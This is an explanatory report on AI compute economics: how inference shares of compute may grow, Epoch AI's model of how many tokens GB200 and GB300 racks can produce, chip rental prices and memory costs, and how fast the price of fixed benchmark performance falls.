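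Reasoning models and agents use more inference per task. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI accepts this but argues that the extra cost may not last, because reaching a given level of capability quickly gets cheaper. Inference's share of compute then shrinks if customers keep asking for the same work, but it can keep growing if they move on to harder tasks.

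What counts as inference is also becoming less clear. Generating text during reinforcement learning is part of training, although it is the same operation as serving a customer. For this reason, Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at a lower fraction of their peak speed during reinforcement learning. Developers also use models to write training data, and their researchers use coding agents. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

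Forecasters can classify compute by its purpose or by the operation the chips perform. An agent that runs experiments for OpenAI counts as R&D by purpose but as inference by operation, and it competes directly with customers for the same capacity. Forecasting revenue requires classifying compute by purpose, since only customers' use brings in money. Classifying it by operation is more useful for estimating how many tokens a developer produces in total.

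In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, the share of compute counted as inference depends heavily on whether compute is classified by purpose or by operation. Dean expected the leading company in 2027 to use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, 20% for training runs, 20% for serving customers and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Classified by purpose, only the 20% for serving customers counts as inference. If compute is classified by operation, generating data and running AI researchers also count, which raises the share to 45–50% before counting the text that models produce during reinforcement learning.

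### Forecasts to 2030

Dean forecasts that a year from now, inference for customers will take a smaller share of compute than OpenAI gave it in 2025. The reasoning is that once AI can do AI research, a developer will value its own use of the models above what customers would pay. Rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI gives this some support. But OpenAI and Anthropic also need revenue to pay for long-term computing contracts, which limits how much compute they can withhold from customers.

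OpenAI's recent spending suggests the opposite trend. Its inference spending grew from $1.8 billion in 2024 to between $6 billion and $8 billion in 2025, or 3.4× to 4.4×, while its R&D compute spending grew 1.6× to 2.1×. If the ratio of inference to R&D spending kept growing 1.6× a year, the lowest rate consistent with those figures, inference's share would rise from 36% in 2025 to about 86% in 2030. This extrapolates five years from a single year's change, and the resulting share would be close to the edge of the range that Erdil's argument allows.

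A much smaller difference in growth rates would still make inference the main use of compute by 2030. Suppose a developer splits its compute evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and its total then grows 2.5× a year. Inference would reach three quarters of the total in 2030 if it grew 2.7× a year and R&D compute grew 2.2×. R&D compute would still be almost 50 times as large as in 2025, so training could keep growing quickly even if inference comes to dominate.

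William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate growth in inference without forecasting its share. They put the growth of inference compute at about 2.5× a year and the growth of inference efficiency, meaning how much work of a given quality each unit of compute can do, at about 10×. Together these increase the amount of work that AI systems can do by

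2.5 × 10 = 25× a year

Most of this growth comes from efficiency, so an error in the efficiency estimate matters more than an error in inference's share of compute. If that share rose from a half to three quarters over five years, inference compute would grow 2.7× a year instead of 2.5×, and combined growth would rise from 25× to 27×. If efficiency improved 5× a year instead of 10×, combined growth would fall to 12.5×.

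## How many tokens the world's chips can produce

The number of tokens developers can produce depends on more than the share of compute they give to inference, because chips often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a model of inference that accounts for both, and used it to estimate how many output tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6.

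### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. At each decode step, an operation called attention relates the newest token to all the earlier ones. The chips store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so they don't have to process the earlier text again.

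Chips have to load the model's weights from memory before they can calculate with them. In prefill, they load the weights once to process thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In decode, they load the weights and each user's KV cache to produce one token per user. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processors.

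Epoch AI calculates two times for each stage and takes the longer one:

compute time = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per second

data-movement time = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

stage time = the longer of the two

This is a reasonable approximation because one time is often much longer than the other. When they are similar, the chips can do much of the work in parallel, for instance by loading the next layer's weights while calculating the current layer.

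### A worked example with one rack

Epoch AI's main example is a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips, which can perform 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and move 576 terabytes of data per second. The rack serves B users at once, where B is the batch size. Each user sends 8,000 input tokens and receives 1,000 output tokens.

Kimi K2.6's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The KV cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. It is this small because Kimi K2.6 stores it in compressed form. This at least triples the arithmetic for attention during decode but greatly reduces the data to move.

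Prefill takes 64 billion FLOP per token for the weights, or about 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP for the whole prompt. At peak speed the rack does this in 0.7 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Loading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, and storing the KV cache adds almost no time.

During decode, the rack has to load all 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once per output token. That takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the batch. Reading one user's KV cache 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds.

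| Stage | Compute time (ms) | Data-movement time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

At any batch size, compute takes longer than data movement in prefill, while the reverse is true in decode. If the rack finished one stage before starting the other, a batch would take 868 + 1.5 × B milliseconds.

#### Batching and chunked prefill

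Batching spreads the 868 milliseconds of weight loading over more users. A rack serving one user would spend nearly all its time loading weights and produce about 1,150 tokens per second. With 100 users, it would load the same weights in the same time and produce almost 100 times as many tokens.

Running the stages separately wastes capacity, since the memory is mostly idle during prefill and the processors are mostly idle during decode. A technique called chunked prefill uses the spare arithmetic during decode to start on the next batch's prompts. The time for a full cycle is then whichever is longer, all the compute or all the data movement:

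cycle time = the longer of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

rack output = 1,000 × B ÷ cycle time

The two times are equal at a batch size of 869. Adding users increases the rack's output up to that point, because data movement is the limit. Beyond it, arithmetic is the limit, and more users only make the service slower for each of them.

| Users at once | Cycle time | Rack output (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
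|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 447,000 | 890 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 15 s | 667,000 | 67 |

Without chunked prefill, a batch of 869 would take 2.17 seconds, and the rack would produce only 400,000 tokens per second.

Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives a maximum of 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second, slightly below the 667,000 from these formulas, partly because chunked prefill works less well for attention, where each user has a separate KV cache. The article is also inconsistent about the compute time for decode, giving both 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per user. The lower value would move the switch to about 1,090 users and raise the simple maximum to 770,000 tokens per second.

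Longer prompts increase compute time faster than data-movement time, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller batch size. Epoch AI finds that this happens at about 130 users when each prompt has 25,000 input tokens.

#### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass and therefore a full load of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that when data movement is the limit, the best implementations triple decode speed at a given batch size. Prefill takes as long as before, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

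In the formula, getting three tokens from each pass would cut the data-movement time from 869 + 0.5 × B to about 290 + 0.17 × B milliseconds. If checking wrong guesses took no extra arithmetic, the rack would reach its maximum output with about 220 users instead of 869, and each user would get faster answers. The maximum would stay the same, because speculative decoding doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

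#### The trade-off in measured results

Tests on real hardware show the same conflict between total output and speed for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the industry group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to these racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,900 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second and nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds, but total output fell to 804 tokens per second.

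A capacity estimate needs a minimum speed, which Epoch AI sets at 35 tokens per second for each user. With such a minimum, capacity also depends on how operators schedule the work. Some run prefill and decode on the same chips, while others use separate groups of chips for each. According to Nexithon Technologies, a research system called TaiChi completed up to 40% more requests within its speed targets than the best systems using either arrangement.

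### Calibrating the model

The formulas so far assume that chips reach their rated speeds and that software adds no delay. To correct for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public collection of thousands of inference tests run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI compared the predicted and measured times to the first token and between later tokens for 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6, on various Nvidia systems. It then chose the corrections that made the typical error smallest.

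Epoch AI's model fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which Epoch AI didn't model separately.

These corrections reduce the rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second, or 63% of the ideal figure. That is close to the 65% for arithmetic, as expected for a rack with enough users that arithmetic limits its output. Reaching that limit takes more users than in the ideal case because real chips fall further short of their rated bandwidth than of their rated arithmetic speed. With chips at 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, the simple formulas show arithmetic becoming the limit at about 4,500 users instead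 of 869, or at about 550 with speculative decoding, before counting the fixed delay.

The 400,000 figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from smaller systems. The largest Kimi tests used far fewer than 72 chips. Before calibration, Epoch AI's formulas overestimated test output by a factor of five on average, though by less at high output. If they also overestimated a full rack's output fivefold, the rack would produce only about 130,000 tokens per second.

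### The world estimate

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s, a later version that does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. Epoch AI assumed all of them were in 72-chip racks, which gives 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. At 400,000 tokens per second each, the GB200 racks alone would produce about 11 billion tokens per second. The table shows Epoch AI's totals for both types, along with the number of requests and total tokens they imply.

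| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | Requests per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 20 million | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 6 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 500,000 | 65 billion |

This is between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens per month for each person in the world. The shortest requests resemble ordinary chatbot use. The average coding-agent request has about 25,000 input tokens in two sets of usage data, and long coding sessions can easily exceed 128,000.

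These totals could underestimate how many tokens the world could sell, because they leave out older Nvidia chips and other companies' chips, which make up about 60% of the world's AI compute. But they could also be too high, since Epoch AI assumes that every rack is installed and running inference at full load day and night, while developers use much of their compute for training and experiments.

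The totals also depend heavily on the choice of model. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May, but it was only about as capable as GPT-5. Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a model needed four times as much arithmetic and data movement per token, all the totals would fall to about a quarter.

### Why long agent sessions use so much capacity

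The chips can serve only a fortieth as many requests with 128,000 input tokens as with 8,000, although the prompts are 16 times as long. The extra work comes mainly from attention. The work done with the weights grows in proportion to the prompt's length, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds per request on the GB200 rack at peak speed. Attention compares each token with those before it, so its work grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt 16 times as long takes 256 times as much, which raises the time spent on attention from about 0.3 to roughly 75 milliseconds.

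Long prompts also fill the rack's memory. At 128,000 tokens, each user's KV cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it for every output token or group of speculative guesses. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. After loading the weights, it has room for about 41,000 users with short requests but only about 2,900 with long ones.

Real agents' requests can be even more lopsided toward input. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX from 393 Claude Code sessions that users had shared. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in these sessions had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If the racks had to process every such prompt from the beginning, they could produce only around 200 million output tokens per second.

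Agents mostly resend text that is already cached. Epoch AI's May model treats every request as new, so it overstates the arithmetic these agents need. For example, if 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is cached, prefill takes about 4 milliseconds at peak arithmetic speed instead of 85. Memory bandwidth then becomes the main limit, because reading the KV cache to write 1,000 tokens one at a time still takes 8 milliseconds at full bandwidth, or 26 at the calibrated 30%.

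Keeping the KV cache available is difficult because an agent often pauses while it runs a test or waits for another program, and its cache occupies memory in the meantime. According to SemiAnalysis, operators move caches to slower memory or solid-state drives, and send each conversation back to the chips that hold its earlier results.

The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested how much this can help. According to Nexithon Technologies, they ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, handling 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours per configuration. When the caches could use only the chips' own memory, 60% of the prefill work repeated processing the system had already done. Adding shared solid-state storage multiplied the number of output tokens per chip-hour by 3.7. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose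 from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had a reason to choose a test that favoured it, but the result shows that two systems with identical chips can have very different capacities.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips by how much inference they can do instead of by peak FLOP/s. Jason Li introduced it in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It expresses each chip's capacity as the number of GB300s that could do the same amount of inference on a fixed set of agent workloads.

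The results differ greatly from those implied by H100-equivalents (H100e). A GB300 equals 2.5 H100s by peak 8-bit operations, but roughly 25 on the agent workloads, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Nexithon Technologies.

Memory could account for much of this difference. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 weights would leave 140 gigabytes for KV caches, enough for about 31 users with 128,000-token prompts, or 4 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 4,500 such users, or 62 per chip. Each GB300 can therefore hold 16 times as many long conversations as an H100, and with larger batches, each load of the weights serves more users.

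Capacity also depends on how the chips are connected. According to the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the two use the same processor design. When 72 chips joined by fast links share one copy of the model's weights, each loads about 7 gigabytes per pass, compared with more than 60 when eight chips share it.

Other organisations have moved towards similar measures. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt without falling below set speeds. This measure is more useful to an operator with a fixed power supply, but the results depend on the chosen sessions and speeds.

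### What this means for forecasts that count FLOP

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6×, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The average unit of computing power became almost 1.8 times as productive for agents. A forecaster who counted only growth in FLOP/s would have missed more than 40% of the year-end capacity to run agents.

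The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose two developers each have 1 million H100e, one in H100s and the other in GB300s. Their peak arithmetic is equal, but by the index's figures the developer with GB300s can run about ten times as many agents.

Agent capacity may not keep growing so much faster than FLOP/s, since part of the gap comes from replacing one generation of chips with another. Suppose the world starts with 10 million H100e, half H100s and half GB300s, and then buys only GB300s. If the total grows 2.6× in the first year, agent capacity grows 3.9×. If the total grows 2.5× in the second year, agent capacity grows only 2.8×, because GB300s already provide nearly all of it. To keep agent capacity growing much faster than FLOP/s, chip makers would have to keep improving memory and connections faster than arithmetic.

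In its May model, Epoch AI projected that arithmetic capacity would grow 3.4× a year and memory bandwidth 4.1×. For a fixed AI model, it concluded that inference capacity would grow about 3.4× a year at every request length. The faster growth in bandwidth helped long requests little, probably because each prompt was new, so most of the work was arithmetic. Growth in memory should matter more for agents that reuse their caches.

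The 3.4× rate now looks too high for arithmetic and was too low for agents over the past year. The table applies each rate to the 500 million output tokens per second for long requests at the end of 2025:

| Growth per year | Basis | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | Recent growth in 8-bit computing | 1.3 billion | 9 billion |
| 3.4× | Epoch AI's May model | 1.7 billion | 20 billion |
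| 4.6× | Recent growth in agent capacity | 2.3 billion | 49 billion |

The highest projection assumes that every year brings an improvement like the past year's. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks could provide the next such improvement. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that they produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300 racks on recorded coding-agent tasks. This is an upper figure from Nvidia's own test, so the average gain is probably smaller. Even a fraction of that gain would make agent capacity grow faster than FLOP/s again once Vera Rubin racks become a large part of the stock.

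Epoch AI has also estimated how many agents future chips could support. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, one of the bottlenecks in chip production, into GB300-equivalent chips. They conclude that these chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or up to nearly 2 billion using cheap models. Delays in building data centres could postpone some of this capacity.

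The May model gives a similar result for capable models. At the end of 2025, 500 million tokens per second would serve about 14 million agents at 35 tokens per second each. If capacity grew 3.4× a year, it would serve about 165 million agents at the end of 2027, or about 97 million if it grew 2.6× a year.

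## What chip time and a fixed level of AI performance cost

Forecasts of AI spending use prices for computing power, an hour of a chip's time, and a given level of AI performance. These prices can move in opposite directions, so a forecaster who substitutes one for another can get even the direction of change wrong. Hardware has historically provided about 30% more computing per dollar each year, but chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, while the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling several-fold a year.

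### Computing per dollar

When computing per dollar improves 30% in a year, the same computing costs 23% less, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. Progress may be slower for the rest of this decade. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) assumes that computing per dollar will improve 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and only 10% a year if the memory shortage lasts until 2030. At 10% a year, the cost of computing would take more than seven years to halve, compared with 2.6 years at 30%.

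Every AI chip comes packaged with a large amount of memory. According to Matsuoka, contract prices for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second. Memory now accounts for 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. New factories won't add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and the leaders of SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, have warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

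An increase of this size can cancel a year of progress in chip design. If memory made up a third of the cost of parts and its price rose 90%, the parts would cost 30% more, and memory's share would reach 49%. Buyers wouldn't necessarily pay 30% more, because the chip maker could accept a smaller profit. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is also sold under separate contracts, so its price may not follow that of ordinary DRAM.

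### Chip rents in 2026

Most AI companies rent at least some of their chips by the hour. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices in early 2026, since both were signing large new contracts with cloud companies. Prices rose again in the autumn, when the cloud company Nebius increased its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

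There is no single market price for a chip-hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for the H100 in the same week of October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers two newer Nvidia chips in late November:

| Chip | Measure | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals, 16 October | $2.74 |
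| H100 | Median advertised rate, 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| B200 | Implied rent, 28 November | $9.52 |
| B300 | Implied rent, 28 November | $10.85 |

The index of completed H100 rentals gives more weight to large deals, which probably come with discounts. The advertised rate is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, and it's possible that nobody rented at those prices. Short-term changes are also noisy. In the last week of November, the rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% while the price of the very similar B300 fell 5.7%.

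Nvidia describes an even stronger market. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips at twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. A renewal at double the price would match the October index only if the original contract had cost about $1.37 an hour, which would have been cheap. Nvidia may therefore have been describing its best cases, which it has a reason to emphasise because customers will pay more for new chips if they expect old ones to hold their value.

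### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Better hardware lowers the cost of adding computing power, but chip rents depend on what customers will pay for chips that are already running. Companies need months or years to add capacity, so when demand grows faster than supply, rents rise until some customers drop out. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4×.

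Matsuoka's cost model shows how far a rent can rise above an owner's costs. It spreads the price of the chip and its supporting equipment over four years, or 35,040 hours:

cost per hour = (chip price × 1.5) ÷ 35,040 + electricity + $0.25

The factor of 1.5 covers the rest of the system, and the $0.25 covers operations. For an H100 bought at $25,000, the formula gives $1.07 for the hardware, 7 cents for electricity and 25 cents for operations, a total of $1.39 an hour. The October rent of $2.74 was about twice that. After four years the hardware is paid off and the chip costs 32 cents an hour to run, so an owner can profit from an old H100 even if its rent falls a lot.

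The gap is larger for new chips. Matsuoka's assumptions imply a cost of about $2.76 an hour for a GB300 bought in 2026, while the similar B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in November. The formula leaves out interest and idle time, so real margins are smaller, but these costs are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, and much of the November rent probably reflects scarcity.

Higher rents don't necessarily make tokens more expensive, because

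cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

A B300 rents for about four times as much as an H100 but is much better value for coding agents. According to Epoch AI's inference index, a B300 in an eight-chip server can do roughly 13 times as much agent work as an H100, so the same work would cost about 70% less at the rents in the table. The B300 looks like poor value when measured in H100e because its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's.

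This difference helps explain how AI use could become cheaper in a year when chip rents rose. On the same earnings call, Nvidia's finance chief said the cost of producing a token had fallen nearly 60% since May. If that pace continued for a full year, the cost would fall to about a sixth. DoNews doesn't specify which model or chips the figure covers, so the figure is a weak basis for a forecast.

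### The price of a fixed level of performance

To measure how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper, Epoch AI first chooses a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on a test of science questions. It then goes through models in order of release and records each one that reaches that score at a lower price than any earlier model that did. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of those prices and converts the slope into an annual rate.

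The science test, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions at PhD level. GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly. Epoch AI recorded these prices for models that did at least as well, counting three input tokens for every output token:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
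| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a lower rate, a factor of 27 a year, because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Most of the fall happened within three months in early 2024, and the price hardly changed in the next seven months. The March drop also depended on Claude 3 Haiku exactly matching the required score of 33%, on a test where scores have a typical error of about 3 points.

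Epoch AI's range of 9× to 900× a year covers six benchmarks and various scores, with a median of 50×. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell the slowest, measured over a year and a half. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell the fastest, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. That rate is based on only four prices over seven months, so annualizing it assumes that the price would have kept falling as fast for another five months.

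Prices fell faster in the later part of the data. When Epoch AI excluded models from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. Its price data end in February 2025, so the range of 9× to 900× does not cover 2026.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found much slower declines with newer data and a different method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. A model that "thinks" at length therefore counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and they fitted this equation:

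log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

Here, performance is a transformed benchmark score, and c is the rate at which the price of a given level of performance changes. The main results include only models that beat all earlier ones on score or price. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

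To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware, so their decline mostly reflects better technology. Dividing it by the improvement in hardware leaves an estimate of algorithmic progress:

| Cause of the fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
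|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The competition row is the ratio between the decline for all models and the decline for open ones. It varies the most, while the estimates for algorithms nearly agree. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and designs that use only some of a model's weights for each token.

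The estimate for algorithms should probably be slightly higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat a 30% improvement in hardware as a 30% fall in cost, so they divide by 1.43. But the Epoch AI figure they cite is for 30% more performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That change raises the algorithmic rate to about 3.6× a year on both benchmarks.

The choice of which models to include has a larger effect. With all open models included, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers designed many of the other models for goals such as speed rather than a low price for this score. That is plausible, and buyers who care about cost would choose from the cheapest models anyway. But the 3× figure describes the best value available at each date, not the average model. Its 90% interval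 on GPQA Diamond is also wide, from 1.5× to 6.8×.

The evidence is weaker still for real programming work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in existing software, prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval runs from a 1.5-fold rise to a 32-fold fall. The study had only 21 prices for this benchmark, and too few open models to separate out the effect of algorithms.

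*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the GPQA estimate with three other measures of efficiency. It gives inference prices half the total weight and the other three measures a sixth each. It also notes that the algorithmic part of the price decline is close to the rate for pretraining. A rate of about 3× a year is much lower than the 10× that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed for inference efficiency. Using 3× would lower their projected growth in the amount of work AI systems can do from 25× to 7.5× a year.

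### Objections to using the fixed-performance price

Some of the measured price decline may come from models that do better on benchmarks than in practice. Epoch AI notes that developers may accidentally train on benchmark questions or use what they know about a benchmark to guide training, and that the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024. The fastest price declines began at about the same time. A cheap model tuned this way can match GPT-4's score but be less useful. Neither study adjusts for this, so both may overstate how quickly useful performance gets cheaper.

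Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its price trends because they may use many times more tokens than other models for the same question. It also checked six trends using the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest difference was 200× a year instead of 400×.

Newer reasoning models often need fewer tokens, but cost doesn't fall in proportion. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) retells an example from Epoch AI's data. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. OpenAI's list prices per million output tokens were $4.40 for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so the output cost fell from about $189 to $70. Over those eight months, token use fell 8.6-fold but cost fell only 2.7-fold, equivalent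 to about 4.4-fold a year.

The most important objection for company budgets is that buyers lose the saving when they move to the newest model. In December 2024, a company could have switched from GPT-4 to Phi 4 and got the same GPQA score at 1/300 of the price per token, but few companies wanted to stay at GPT-4's level.

### List prices of successive frontier models

The price of the leading models has followed no steady trend:

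| Model | Released | Input / output, per million tokens | Average at three input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 / $60 | $37.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 / $75 | $30.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 / $15 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 / $75 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | $4.81 |
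| Claude Opus 4.7 | First half of 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |

OpenAI raised its price by 40% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic kept the same price from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, released 14 months later, then cut its prices by two thirds before doubling them with Fable 5.1. Between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5.2, the average price fell by a little under half in more than two and a half years, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year. This is far slower than any estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls.

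These averages exclude cached input, which makes up most of what coding agents read. Cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens with Opus 4.7, two and a half times as much as with Fable 5.2. The typical coding request costs 6 cents with Opus 4.7 and 8.4 cents with Fable 5.2. With 128,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, the request costs about 12 cents with either model, even though Fable 5.2's main prices are 60% higher. A company whose agents run long sessions could therefore have upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2 at almost no extra cost per request, apart from any charge for putting text into the cache.

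Prices for cheaper models fell more steadily. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, combined price data on several hundred models and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class (a 1.9× decline per year) and every 1.55 years for the middle class (1.6× per year). These declines are much slower than those for a fixed level of performance because the models in each class also improved.

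The prices companies pay can fall faster than list prices. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, an expense management company, showing that the average price across major providers fell by three quarters in one year. Part of this fall may be due to a change in the mix of tokens. Caching cuts the cost of a typical coding request at Fable 5.2's prices by almost two thirds, so a shift from uncached requests to coding agents could produce most of a fall this large without any change in list prices.

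### The cost of completing a task at the frontier

Reaching the highest available score has become more expensive, even though matching earlier scores has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the models that set new records on their three benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year. Both trends can hold because a slightly better result can take so many more tokens that its total cost rises even as each token gets cheaper.

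Higher spending accounts for much of the apparent progress on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning made models better at these tasks without making them more expensive to run.

The 3× to 18× range comes from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and developers trying to set a record have little reason to save money. OpenAI's o3, an extreme example, cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Average costs across all models grew much less. On SWE-bench Verified they stayed roughly constant, although a full run cost thousands of dollars with some models.

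Fixing the same kind of software bug should therefore get several times cheaper for an employer each year. But if engineers use each new model for harder work that takes it longer, the cost per task can stay level or rise.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that new techniques and better data raise training efficiency about 3× a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. If training compute also grows 5× a year, models improve each year as much as they would from 15× more compute with unchanged methods.

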